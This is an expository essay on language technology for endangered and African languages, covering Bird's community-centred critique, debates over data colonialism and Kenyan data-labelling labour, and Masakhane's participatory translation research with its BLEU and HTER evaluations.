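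Bird writes that after 25 years there is little evidence that documentation has played a significant part in saving languages. Technologists have even less evidence for their tools, because they test only the first steps, usually with a prototype and an error rate. Testing whether the tools help save languages would be very hard, since a language's fate takes a generation to become clear and no one can randomly give apps to some languages and withhold them from others. The lack of evidence should make people less confident that technology can save languages, but it doesn't show that the tools are useless.

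Evidence from British Columbia on whether technology helps young people learn Indigenous languages is mixed. Williams reports on a survey of the province's public schools, in which only one region used technology to give pupils access to an Indigenous language. The pupils there preferred learning face to face and didn't find the technology helpful. But in a speech reported by The Wellness Almanac, Williams said the census shows more young people speaking their languages, and she credited this partly to the online access that a First Nations organisation provides. Neither observation separates the effect of technology from that of teachers and families.

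Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla (2026), in *Beyond Good Intentions*, examined how researchers defend such promises. They annotated 100 papers on multilingual or low-resource NLP, working mainly from the abstracts and introductions. Serving a community was a goal in 55 per cent of the papers, and reducing inequality in 48 per cent. But 42 per cent relied on weak support, such as anecdotes, perceived threats or the researchers' own earlier work, and 14 per cent presented a technical tool as the answer to a social or political problem without showing how it would help. They also compared ten of these papers with ten on the same tasks in English or Chinese. Researchers working on English and Chinese mostly kept to technical aims, while those working on smaller languages were more likely to promise disaster relief or calmer ethnic relations, sometimes based on a single benchmark.

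Another 11 per cent made unsupported claims to be saving a language or helping to decolonise, so Bird's complaint now applies to some of the people who use his vocabulary. That figure probably overstates how common such claims are, because Ousidhoum and colleagues found some of the papers by searching for words like "revival" and "decolonization". They studied what researchers promise, and nobody has yet tracked the languages to see whether those promises came true.

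### Five conditions for keeping a language in use

Bird proposes a stricter framework from the linguists Paul Lewis and Gary Simons, who describe four levels at which a language can remain stable. People may read and write it, with schools to support them; they may speak it at every age without writing it; they may keep a few words as a mark of who they are; or it may survive only in a good archive. To stay at any of these levels, a language must meet five conditions, known by the initials FAMED.

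Suppose engineers build a speech recogniser for a language with 3,000 speakers, nearly all of whom also speak English. It gets nine words in ten right, and they advertise it for dictating text messages.

| Condition | What it requires | The invented speech recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | people have uses for the language | Dictated messages would be a new use, but speakers already send each other voice messages |
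| Acquisition | learners can reach the level those uses demand | Subtitles on recorded stories could help learners who read |
| Motivation | people see some benefit in learning it | Having the language on a phone may raise its standing, though it won't get anyone a job |
| Environment | governments and other bodies favour it | A public grant paid for the software, but the school teaches only in English |
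| Differentiation | people keep some uses for this language and others for the dominant one | The phone also takes dictation in English, and makes fewer mistakes |

Bird thinks differentiation, the last row, may be the hardest condition for technology to meet, because people who can do the same thing in the dominant language easily slip back into it. Now suppose the engineers leave the software as it is and use it to search 400 hours of recordings of elders for the names of places and plants, so that teachers can play the right passage to children on a walk. The recogniser now supports a use that belongs to the language and that English can't replace. Its error rate is the same in both cases, so the usual evaluation wouldn't show the difference.

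Bird applies the conditions to his own diagram of documentation and concludes that it covers acquisition and environment but leaves out functions, motivation and differentiation. The conditions are most useful as a checklist for spotting what a plan leaves out. They don't specify how much motivation is enough or whether strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another, and Bird gives no figures for how often languages that meet all five survive.

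### Starting with the speakers

To avoid repeating colonial habits, Bird advises newcomers to sit down with people before choosing a tool, have a cup of tea, and talk about families, places and what is happening to the language. In Aboriginal Australia this is called yarning, and scholars there treat it as a research method. Goals should come out of these conversations, and they may surprise a linguist. In one Australian survey, most people cared less about speaking an ancestral language well than about strengthening their connection to it and their sense of identity. Funding may favour other goals, since national programmes prefer to fund activities that communities have less control over.

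Bird also suggests that engineers put more work into vehicular languages, which people use outside their own community, since speakers already rely on these for most of what standard technology does. He thereby accepts much of the argument for access, provided engineers pick the right language. For ancestral languages, he suggests helping people pass on knowledge that matters to them and supporting learners who want to make their own spoken materials.

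Bird would judge the results differently too, by asking how much of the money went to Indigenous participants, what the community received, whether people can keep it running after the researchers leave, and what they think of it. Following the economist Amartya Sen, he would also ask whether the technology makes people more able to live in ways they have reason to value. In NLP, a "shared task" is a contest in which research teams compete on the same data. Bird would like tasks to be shared between researchers and speakers.

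These measures would catch failures that an error rate misses, but they are harder to compare across projects. A researcher who has spent five years making friends in a place would also find it hard to report that the work achieved nothing. Bird's proposal to ask the participants helps only if they feel free to be blunt.

### What other researchers in Australia report

For *It's how you do things that matters* (2024), Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson, all at Google, interviewed 17 researchers about how they work on language technology projects in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. They held the hour-long interviews between October 2022 and June 2023, starting with people they knew of and asking them to recommend others.

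All 17 said that a project must start from a need in the community, and that recognising one takes a long relationship. They all wanted researchers to make clear at the start what each side would get. Most said that communities wanted the technology chiefly to pass on their culture. Several wanted to make old recordings easier to search, and others asked for work on vehicular languages such as Aboriginal English and Australian Kriol, or on Aboriginal sign languages. One called apps and websites "disposable" and preferred a durable archive.

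Some disagreed, at least in part, with Bird's emphasis on the local. They favoured designing a tool with one community and then reusing its "digital shell", a template that other communities could fill and adapt. This would let engineers keep some of the economies of scale that make large projects attractive.

The interviews show that many people who do the work share Bird's approach, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Of the 17 people interviewed, 12 were not Indigenous, five were Aboriginal, and none came from a Torres Strait Islander community. The field is also small, and people who recommend one another are likely to think alike. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They recommend that researchers work through a community's representative bodies, which already have local standing and can balance the power of a university or company. This answers the question of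 who decides more definitely than Bird does, although a representative body may be the kind of gatekeeper he warns about.

### Five years in Arnhem Land

In 2020 Bird regretted that he had not found a way to write his paper with an Indigenous colleague. *Centering the Speech Community* (Bird and Yibarbuk, 2024), written partly as a conversation, describes what happened to his plans in Arnhem Land. Dean Yibarbuk is a Gurrgoni man and senior elder who speaks 16 languages and chaired the boards of the ranger organisation and the school where Bird worked. The paper won an award at a conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

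Bird had arrived in 2016 intending to collect a million words of transcribed speech in Kunwinjku, which has about 2,000 speakers, and to bring all the usual technologies to the language. People missed recording sessions, or changed the subject and drifted away. Over three years he and his students ran six two-week workshops, where people tried transcription but soon tired of it. They enjoyed discussing words and their meanings, and nobody said they needed machine translation. They repeatedly wanted his help in teaching children, young rangers and newcomers.

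Bird and Yibarbuk made simple tools for a newcomer. In Arnhem Land, people address each other by kinship terms, and calling out a bare name is rude. Bird started taking selfies with people he met, each with a short recording of what the two should call each other. When he needed a phrase at work, he tried it on a colleague, recorded the correction on his phone, and tested himself on it later. He also recorded guided tours of the settlement, then walked the same route alone while listening to them. Yibarbuk says people were happy to see Bird learn and took it as a sign of respect. They had liked it less when he wrote everything down in notebooks.

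Engineers often use the term "human in the loop" for a person whose corrections improve a machine. Bird and Yibarbuk instead put a machine in the loop to improve the person. The idea is attractive, but Bird was the person whose Kunwinjku improved. The community got a visitor with better manners who could be more useful at the school and with the rangers, which Yibarbuk clearly values. The two have only begun to explore whether such tools help local children learn from their elders. They did not measure any of these effects and had no other community for comparison.

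Reviewers of this and related papers usually complained that the findings might not apply elsewhere. Bird and Yibarbuk reply that this demand is misplaced. They say other people can't copy their designs but can copy their order of work, which is to find out what a community is already doing before deciding what to build. They also extend their criticism beyond Australia. They attribute calls for more literacy in local languages, as a basis for NLP, to a "Eurocentric position", and cite Adebara and Abdul-Mageed's *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* as the example.

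## The argument that data, labour and profit flow out of Africa

Bird is mainly concerned with who has authority over a language, but other critics begin with who gets the money. They argue that Africans supply much of the data and labelling work for AI and then become its customers, while American and European companies own the systems and keep most of the profit. Even a project that satisfied Bird, in which Yorùbá speakers asked for a translation tool, helped to design it and liked the result, could leave a foreign company with all the revenue. Questions about pay and ownership at least have factual answers, though many of those answers are in private contracts.

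### Land, labour and data

The best-known version of the argument about Africa is *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), by the Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane. It compares colonial governments, which ruled by force, with technology companies that control the platforms and payment systems people depend on. In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it would map the population density of most of Africa using satellite images, and presented this as humanitarian work. Birhane argues that the company had given itself the authority to decide what counts as knowledge about where Africans live. She also objects to talk of "data mining" and a "data rich continent", because it treats people as raw material that anyone may take.

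She argues that imported software makes African countries economically dependent and leaves little room for local products. She cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of its software, so that local programmers mostly write add-ons. Her main example of profit leaving the continent is mobile finance. Two of Kenya's most prominent lending apps, Branch and Tala, operate from California. Safaricom, the Kenyan phone company, reported a profit of $620 million in 2019, which went into dividends. Britain's Vodafone held 40 per cent of the shares and other investors, mainly foreign, held 25 per cent. On these figures, a large part of the profit would have left Kenya, but the Kenyan government, which owned the remaining 35 per cent, would have received about $217 million.

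Birhane says her target is the business model of the big technology companies. She doesn't reject AI, or even AI from the West, and she praises a Kenyan researcher's model for spotting disease in cassava plants. Her examples come from finance, mapping, health and surveillance, so anyone who applies her argument to a translation system has to show that the money moves in the same way.

Nick Couldry, of the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, of the State University of New York, argue that data colonialism is worldwide. In an interview with D'Alton, they define it as an emerging way of organising society in which elites try once again to take the world's resources for themselves. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, Couldry and Mejias (2021) insist that they mean this literally. European powers seized land, resources and labour, and the proceeds helped to pay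 for industrial capitalism. Companies now turn everyday life into data and make money from it. Couldry and Mejias consider this a seizure on the same scale, which may prepare the way for a new stage of capitalism as the earlier one did. They see the West and China as the two centres of data colonialism, and expect its effects to be worst where it overlaps with the legacy of earlier colonialism.

In their view it can happen anywhere, because people everywhere produce data. A Welsh speaker and a Hausa speaker whose posts go into the same training corpus have both had something taken from them. The theory is so broad that by itself it explains little about Africa.

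The third account comes partly from inside the industry. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Marie-Therese Png at Oxford. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) want engineers to use colonial history to foresee harm, and they describe three patterns to look for. In algorithmic oppression, automated decisions deepen the disadvantage of groups already treated unjustly. In algorithmic exploitation, the industry takes unfair advantage of people, for instance by paying them very little to label data. In algorithmic dispossession, rules concentrate assets and rights in a few hands.

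One of their examples of exploitation is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tried out its tools in the Nigerian election of 2015 and the Kenyan election of 2017. They say it chose these countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker, and that it intended to use the tools later in America and Britain. This fits Nigeria better than Kenya, whose election came after the 2016 American election for which the firm is best known.

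Mohamed and colleagues are more cautious than Couldry and Mejias. They call the labelling industry "a complicated scenario", because it also brings income and flexible work, and they warn that dividing the world into centres and peripheries can reduce people's lives to "West and the rest". Their remedies are also more modest. Couldry and Mejias think reforming particular companies won't be enough, while Mohamed and colleagues suggest that engineers question their own assumptions, learn from people outside the usual centres and develop systems with the communities that will use them.

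### From a speaker to a paying customer

*Mind the data gap(s)* (Markl, 2022) lists questions for finding out who gains from a collection of speech. Markl asks who planned the collection, whose voices are missing, who annotated the recordings, how the project trained and paid them, who owns the result and who benefits. She applies these questions to two English collections, but they work equally well for an African one.

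The table uses WAXAL, Google's African speech collection, as an example because its early stages are public. The first three rows follow the real collection. The last three follow a hypothetical company that uses some of the Ugandan recordings to build a dictation service for clinics in Kampala. These later stages are invented because companies rarely disclose which recordings went into a product.

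| Stage | Who does it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | speakers describe pictures aloud | payment, if any, for the session |
| Labelling | transcribers type out 2,340 of the 14,100 hours | a wage or fee for the work |
| Publishing | African partners keep ownership, and Google releases the data for anyone to reuse | credit, but no income from later use |
| Training | the company refines a speech model on rented servers | rent, for the owner of the servers |
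| Selling | the company charges each clinic a monthly fee | income for as long as clinics subscribe |
| Using | clinics pay, with money from patients or taxpayers | faster medical notes |

The speakers and transcribers are paid once, whereas the company earns revenue every month. This may be fair, because the company also pays for training, support and failed attempts. A start-up in Kampala could use the same recordings and keep its profit in Uganda, although it would probably rent its servers from an American firm and would have less money to survive a slow first year. Some African groups have begun to write licences meant to return part of such revenue.

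Patients in Kampala may gain more from accurate notes than the company earns in fees. Critics who count only revenue miss this benefit, but they would reply that the clinics now depend on a service whose owner can raise the price or shut it down.

### How African researchers become scarcer

In *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023), Held, Harris and colleagues, all then at American universities, looked for such a pattern in the research itself. They argue that datasets, software and hardware perpetuate colonial inequality even when everyone means well. For example, a researcher with no particular interest in English may still choose it because an English dataset already exists, and the resulting paper gives the next researcher another reason to do the same.

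Held and colleagues collected about 58,000 papers published up to September 2022 in the field's main archive. A program assigned each author to a country by the ending of their email address or, if that didn't work, by a postal address or the name of an institution. They then sampled papers from three stages of NLP work. For annotation, they used 2,447 papers from a conference on datasets and evaluation. For modelling, they used 4,940 papers with a phrase such as "our model" in the abstract, and for deployment, 97 papers from industry sessions and workshops on NLP in practice.

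African institutions accounted for about 0.54 per cent of the annotation papers, 0.28 per cent of the modelling papers and none of the deployment papers. South America's shares were 2.1 per cent, 0.33 per cent and zero. The two continents together have 16.4 per cent of the world's internet users. Held and colleagues conclude that inequality "along colonial boundaries" grows as NLP research builds on earlier NLP research.

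The figures support a weaker conclusion, that African institutions were nearly absent from every stage. Africa's shares correspond to roughly 13 annotation papers and 14 modelling papers, so African researchers published about as much at both stages. Their share halved because researchers elsewhere published far more modelling papers, above all in China, whose share rose from 3.5 per cent of annotation papers to 29.4 per cent of modelling papers. China itself suffered a good deal from colonial powers, so its rise does not fit a simple division between colonisers and colonised. The lack of African papers among the 97 on deployment means little, since at Africa's modelling rate one would expect only about a quarter of a paper. Held and colleagues acknowledge that the deployment sample is small and that developers in poorer countries may have less reason to publish.

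Their evidence on hardware is more useful for the economic argument. They found 2,663 papers that mentioned AI chips from Nvidia, the main supplier. More than half of this use was in China and the United States, and a paper that used such a chip was 22.7 per cent more likely to come from one of those two countries than a paper chosen at random. African developers can rent a finished model over the internet instead, but they have to accept the provider's terms. Held and colleagues cite studies that found higher prices and weaker safety protections for speakers of small languages. Prices are higher because providers usually charge by the token, and software designed around English cuts the same sentence into more tokens in many other languages.

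This evidence measures participation in research, not profit. Publication counts can't show whether a Kenyan company earns anything from a Kiswahili product, and the counts cited here end before the recent growth in work on African languages.

### Data work in Nairobi

The evidence on labour is better and comes mostly from Kenya. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Nairobi took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter for ChatGPT. It had contracted to pay the workers' employer, Sama, an outsourcing company with headquarters in San Francisco, $12.50 an hour. After tax, the workers therefore received between 11 and 16 per cent of what OpenAI paid. Sama said that the fee also had to cover its other costs and staff. The wages were close to the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi,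 which *Time* put at $1.52 an hour.

Sama also did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, which meant reviewing posts that users had reported. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator who had taught science at a university before joining. Within weeks he saw his friends' faces in the material on his screen.

Several groups of workers have gone to court. Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba (2026), in *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*, date the litigation to May 2022, when Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued over working conditions. In March 2023 another 43 moderators argued that Meta was responsible for their conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that workers could sue Meta there, although Sama had employed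 them. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports a further suit seeking about $28 million, in which one worker accuses Meta and Sama of intimidation and of dismissing people who didn't comply.

The campaign continued into November 2026, when the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation, investigations and stricter regulation of outsourcing, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court has given outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements. The ruling covers outsourced workers generally, so people who label data could presumably use it too.

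A union can't do much if the client leaves. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would dismiss 1,108 people in Nairobi because it had lost its contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Critics can cite this as proof of dependence on one foreign customer, but it also shows that losing this work hurts the people who do it. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect taken Meta's side. If so, politicians in Nairobi are partly responsible.

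Couldry and Mejias (2024), in *Today's colonial data grab is deepening global inequalities*, treat hidden work of this kind in poorer countries as part of the same colonial pattern. The Kenyan evidence is indirect for African language technology, however, because it concerns people who removed posts from Facebook or labelled text for ChatGPT, not people who recorded Dholuo or transcribed Igbo. A university that hires students to transcribe their own language may pay better or worse than Sama did.

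### Whether "colonial" is the right word

Copying data, unlike taking land, leaves people able to use what they had. A Hausa speaker can still speak Hausa after a company has copied her voice. But copying may still do economic harm. Brazil kept its rubber trees when Kew's agents smuggled out seeds, but plantations grown from those seeds took nearly the whole market. A company with a copy of a Hausa corpus and far more computing power might similarly take the market from a start-up in Kano. That would harm the start-up rather than the speaker, however, and if the corpus is open, the start-up can use it too.

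Many contributors also agree to take part, and some are glad of the money. Where people were asked, this is a good answer to the charge of theft, but developers who gather text from the web seldom ask. Critics reply that consent doesn't make the pay fair. Mohamed and colleagues point out that companies can move work to countries where labour is cheap and the law is lax. A transcriber who asks for more money knows that someone else will accept less. But people who sew shirts for export face the same problem, and most economists would call it weak bargaining power.

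Another difficulty with calling this colonialism is that no company governs Kenya. Couldry and Mejias answer several critics who raise versions of this problem. Segura and Waisbord, who write about Latin America, argue that the methods aren't colonialist because they don't involve brutal physical violence, and prefer the term "data extractivism". Antonio Casilli, a sociologist of digital labour, complains that people use "neocolonial" for any unequal relation between countries, and so portray former colonies as mere victims. The moderators' decision to take Meta to court supports his point about victims. Calzati (2021), in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"*, objects that the theory treats colonialism as having a fixed essence and overlooks its roots in material history.

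Couldry and Mejias concede that physical violence plays a smaller part in data colonialism than in earlier colonialism, but argue that colonial powers always used other methods too, including law and science. They say the core of colonialism was a few people's claim to the whole world's resources. This defends the term by defining it so broadly that a Chinese company collecting data on the residents of Shanghai would count as a coloniser. The term would then no longer distinguish rule over another people from the pursuit of profit at home.

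The critics' best reply draws on colonial history. British rule made English the language of advanced schooling in Kenya, which helps explain why an American company could find people in Nairobi to label English text. Held and colleagues note that the internet's undersea cables follow colonial trade routes. Mohamed and colleagues add that colonial history still affects labour law and its enforcement, and that many data workers live in former colonies. This argument doesn't depend on anyone today wanting an empire, but it suggests that describing the low price of labour in Nairobi as "competitive" leaves out the history behind it.

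History is more useful for explaining how an unequal bargain came about than for deciding what to do next. A lawyer who calls a company a monopoly can complain to a competition authority, and a union that calls a wage unfair can bargain for a higher one, but no similar procedure exists for coloniality. Some people who take colonialism very seriously also object to the language of decolonisation. Held and colleagues avoid the word "decolonial" because it tends to soften concrete demands for the return of land, while the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò thinks that people who talk of decolonisation underrate what Africans have made of modern ideas. Ordinary words are usually more precise for describing pay and prices, and "colonial" is most useful for explaining why the same countries keep getting the bad bargain.

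### What would count against the argument

In the broadest version of data colonialism, Couldry and Mejias count turning human life into data for profit as colonial wherever it happens, so no statistic could refute their claim. Several narrower claims can be tested.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Africans receive a small share of the income from products in African languages | company accounts showing that African workers, data owners and firms receive much of it |
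| foreign tools keep local firms from growing | more successful local firms in languages that foreign tools cover than in similar languages they leave out |
| data workers accept bad terms because they have few alternatives | better pay and conditions than in similar local jobs, for people who could easily move |
| colonial history affects who does the low-paid work, apart from present poverty | the same terms in equally poor countries with and without a colonial past |

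The first claim could be tested using only figures that companies already have but don't publish. The last would be the hardest to test. Language, for instance, would complicate a comparison between Kenya and Ethiopia, which escaped European rule apart from the Italian occupation of 1936 to 1941. Fewer Ethiopians speak English, and a company that chose Nairobi over Addis Ababa for that reason would be responding to one of the effects of British rule.

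## How Masakhane and other African groups organise their own research

Anyone who wants to keep more of this work and its profits in Africa has to show that Africans can do the research. In August 2019 several hundred people met in Nairobi for the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly school for African researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing behind modern AI. Shakir Mohamed, one of the school's founders, co-wrote *Decolonial AI* the following year. Some attendees agreed to build translation systems for African languages together and called their group Masakhane, which means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu.

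In *Masakhane*, Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020) describe the obstacles they hoped to remove. Much of the earlier research sat in closed journals, the proceedings of local conferences or private collections, so nobody could build on it. Researchers were scattered across the continent and seldom met, because flights within Africa were expensive and other countries often refused them visas. Money was also scarce, partly, Orife and colleagues think, because African societies have little hope that their own languages will become a main means of communication. The paper hardly mentions foreign companies, which are central to Birhane's account.

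Masakhane says on its website that its mission is to strengthen research on African languages "for Africans, by Africans". It wants Africans to own and direct the research, and warns foreign universities and companies that it doesn't support "Parachute Research", in which outsiders arrive with a project of little value to the community. It tells anyone looking only for cheap labour, "Masakhane are not just annotators or translators. We are researchers." Foreigners can still join, and several did early on.

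### Six roles in translation research

Nekoto and colleagues set out the thinking behind this in Masakhane's best-known paper. They include students, university staff, an employee of South Africa's parliament, and people at Google and Amazon. They list the people needed to build a good translation system for a language, and explain why African languages often lack them.

| Role | What these people do | What often stands in the way |
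|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | use the translations or feel their effects, and so create demand | little past demand for text in the language, poor access to devices and electricity |
| Content creators | write or record the original material | no suitable keyboard |
| Translators | translate that material | little digital text to work from |
| Curators | select and check material for a dataset | outsiders can't find good sources or spot errors |
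| Language technologists | train the models | few trained people, little computing power |
| Evaluators | judge the translations | most don't speak the language and rely on automatic scores |

For English and French, people fill all six roles and make one another's work easier. Engineers train a translation system on existing text, people use the system to produce more text, and engineers then train a better one. A language such as Fon has too little text for this cycle to start, and the lack of tools gives people another reason to write in French.

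Outsiders with money can hire translators, but errors can go unnoticed when nobody else on the team reads the language. Suppose a curator in Seattle receives a file of English and Luo sentences in which the Luo column has slipped down by one row. The curator doesn't notice, and the model learns to produce the wrong sentences. If the evaluator doesn't read Luo either and tests the model on other rows from the same file, the score may be meaningless.

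Nekoto and colleagues propose that people in every role should come from the countries concerned or speak the language. Where that isn't possible, those who have the missing skills should teach them. They hypothesise that such a team can correct its mistakes sooner and improve its translations faster. In this approach, which they call participatory research, speakers help to choose the questions and interpret the results, as well as volunteering sentences.

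### An open door

Masakhane set no entry requirements, because few people in sub-Saharan Africa go to university. It recruited at the Indaba, at local meetings and on Twitter, and later through press coverage. Members had no fixed roles, so a teacher might join because she wanted lessons in her own language, learn to train a model, and then tell translators which kinds of sentences the model was getting wrong.

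The community worked online, through the chat service Slack and a weekly video call. Members voted on the agendas, which let them choose the research questions. They also published the minutes, so people could miss a few meetings without losing track. More experienced researchers from abroad taught newcomers how to build models and learned about the languages and their speakers in return.

The main teaching tool was a notebook, a web page that combines instructions with code the reader can run. A newcomer chose a language and worked through the page. The code fetched a parallel corpus, set some sentences aside for testing, and trained a translation model on the rest using Joey NMT, a program written for beginners. It ran on a single processor that Google lends out free for a few hours at a time. The newcomer got a score for the model and could post the model, data and results on GitHub, a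 site for sharing code, for others to check or improve.

In most sciences, the first author listed on a paper gets the most credit. Orife and colleagues put the symbol ∀, which means "for all" in logic, in first place to stand for the whole community, and listed the other authors in random order. Nekoto and colleagues also put the symbol first.

### What a year of voluntary work produced

In February 2020 Masakhane had 144 participants in 17 African countries and two countries elsewhere. Nekoto and colleagues report that within a year of its founding it had over 400, from at least 20 countries. Thirty-seven members answered a voluntary survey. Most were undergraduates, and 86.5 per cent (32 people) said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators. The respondents were probably among the keener members.

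The volunteers published 45 benchmarks, each consisting of a trained model and its score on a fixed set of sentences. Forty of the models translated from English into 32 African languages, with eight of those languages having two models trained on different text. Two others translated from French, and three translated into English. Contributors picked the languages they cared about. Sixteen of those languages, including Urhobo, Tiv and Kimbundu, were in the class that Joshi and colleagues had named the left-behinds.

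Some of the models were very poor. BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human one. The better of the two isiZulu models scored 4.9 and the Amharic model 2.0, while the Tshivenda model scored 49.6. Scores are hard to compare across languages, because a language that puts a whole phrase into one long word has fewer words to match. Even so, a translator that scored 2 was unusable. Publishing the poor results did give later researchers a baseline to improve on.

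Other members made new datasets. A Nigerian team translated its own writing, including undergraduate theses and personal religious stories, into Yorùbá and Igbo. In Namibia, one member met with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a technologist obtain translated proceedings that were officially public but buried in internal software. An outsider would have struggled to do any of this, and the parliamentary work depended on the translator and the technologist happening to meet.

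The figure of 400 participants overstates how many people were doing the research. Thirty-two of them contributed the benchmarks, compared with 25 of 144 a few months earlier, when Orife and colleagues wrote that they wanted to help inactive members contribute. Others may have translated, mentored or listened, but the benchmarks don't record this.

Nekoto and colleagues present the project as an experiment and judge it by the number and variety of its participants, languages and results. But they had no comparison group. Testing whether teams of speakers improve translation faster than outsiders would require giving both similar data and computing power and comparing their progress. The project does show that people scattered across a continent, many without formal research training, could build and test translation systems in dozens of languages with very little money.

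Masakhane may also have started at a lucky moment. Joey NMT and the main parallel corpus both came out in 2019 and would have made the work easier for anyone. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021), a survey of the field, found that research on Swahili and Hausa translation rose steeply after 2018 and linked the rise to Masakhane's arrival, but the rise also coincided with the release of these resources.

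### Igbo and Yorùbá

In a small test for the study, eleven volunteer speakers of nine languages corrected 707 machine translations within ten days. Some of the sentences came from a public survey about Covid-19, and others from TED talks. Nekoto and colleagues write that for many of these languages, this was the first time people had evaluated a machine translation system.

The volunteers changed each translation until it was correct. The resulting score, HTER, is the number of changes divided by the number of words in the corrected version. A score of zero means no changes, and a score above 1 means more changes than words. The table shows these scores beside the automatic ones.

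| Language | Sentence pairs for training | BLEU, religious text | HTER, Covid survey | HTER, TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 6,937 | 22.30 | 1.11 | |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,214 | 23.29 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Fon | 27,510 | 31.07 | 0.92 | |
| Luo | 136,459 | 34.33 | | 1.26 |
| Hausa | 333,845 | 41.11 | 0.71 and 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Igbo | 414,467 | 34.85 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Yorùbá | 415,100 | 38.62 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
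| Shona | 712,455 | 30.84 | 0.53 | |
| Kiswahili | 875,558 | 48.94 | | 0.32 |

Igbo and Yorùbá had almost the same amount of training text, and their automatic scores were less than four points apart. On the Covid survey, however, the Igbo evaluator made 85 changes for every 100 words, which meant rewriting nearly all of the text, while the Yorùbá evaluator made nine.

Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to Igbo's many dialects. The training text mixes them, so the model does too. The evaluator had to settle on one dialect and correct everything else to match, so some of the 85 changes would have replaced words that a speaker from another town would have accepted. Evaluators also had to agree on how to translate terms such as "data", or whether to borrow the English word, and find a way to type Igbo's accents without the right keyboard.

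Dialects can't be the whole explanation, because they should have caused the same trouble in the TED talks, where the two languages scored almost the same, 0.55 and 0.51. Yorùbá's 0.09 on the survey is the odd figure. It would mean that a model trained on religious text translated a survey full of new medical vocabulary almost perfectly, but that its translations of general lectures needed over five times as many changes. Perhaps the survey questions were easy to translate into Yorùbá, or perhaps the evaluator let awkward sentences pass.

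There is no way to tell from 39 sentences and, it seems, one evaluator. Hausa was the only language in which two people corrected the Covid survey. Their average scores, 0.71 and 0.64, were fairly close, but they often disagreed about which sentences were worst. The correlation between their sentence scores was 0.56, where 1 would mean they ranked every sentence in the same order. A second Yorùbá speaker might have made many more changes.

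Other results also show that automatic scores can mislead. Fon had a slightly higher BLEU score than Shona, but its Covid translations needed far more correction. Luo scored about the same as Igbo on religious text, but its TED translations needed more changes than they had words, so translating from scratch could have taken less effort. The amount of training text was a better guide to quality than BLEU, though not a perfect one.

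This is good evidence that speakers have to be among the evaluators, since someone who read neither Igbo nor Yorùbá would have reported two equally good systems. It is weaker evidence that speakers have to run the research, because a company could have hired 11 evaluators and learned the same thing. Masakhane contributed people who wanted to know the answer and could find a colleague, friend or relative to help them within days.

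### Learning from missionary text

BLEU scores made the models look better than they were because both the training text and the test sentences came from JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses publications. Orife and colleagues had built JW300 into the notebook because it paired English with 101 African languages, so newcomers did not have to find their own corpus. For the test, the volunteers chose the English sentences that had translations in the most languages. These tend to be common phrases, which a model can memorise.

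The Kiswahili results show how much the choice of text mattered. The test sentences came from JW300, and the model trained on that corpus scored 48.9, whereas one trained on SAWA, another English–Kiswahili corpus, scored 3.6.

A community that set out to repair the damage of colonialism thus learned to build models largely from text that a foreign religious organisation had translated to win converts. Nekoto and colleagues acknowledge the missionary purpose. The community had few other options, because no other public corpus covered nearly as many African languages, and African translators presumably did much of the translating. But the corpus determined which subjects the models could handle, whoever ran the project. It later caused copyright problems too.

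Siminyu and colleagues give the religious bias of JW300 as one reason for AI4D, their programme of grants for new datasets. They began with a competition open to anyone, which drew 52 entries in 15 languages and awarded 13 prizes. The good entries came from teams that already had some experience of NLP research. This counts against the more hopeful reading of Masakhane's openness to newcomers, because beginners needed training and time as well as enthusiasm and native knowledge of a language.

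The organisers then invited nine of the best teams to spend three or four months on larger datasets. These teams met most of the obstacles that Nekoto and colleagues describe, and a few more. People who owned useful text grew suspicious when strangers wanted it. Some languages had several spellings for the same word, so researchers sought help from university language departments and bodies such as the Ewe Academy in Togo. Teams building synthetic voices needed one actor to record every sentence, but actors left halfway through, largely because the pay was too low for so much work, and the recording had to begin again.

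The last stage was a series of contests on Zindi, an African website where data scientists compete to build the best model. As at Masakhane, many more people joined than completed any work. In the contest to recognise farming terms in spoken Luganda, 713 people signed up and 255 appeared on the leaderboard. In the Wolof speech contest, 204 signed up and 19 appeared on the leaderboard.

### From unpaid authors to paid annotators

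Masakhane soon moved beyond translation. In *MasakhaNER*, Adelani, Abbott and colleagues (2021) took on named entity recognition, the task of finding dates and the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Search engines and chatbots rely on it. Given a news report that the Emir of Kano has honoured a man called Zhang after 18 years in Nigeria, a program should mark Zhang as a person, Kano and Nigeria as places, and the 18 years as a date.

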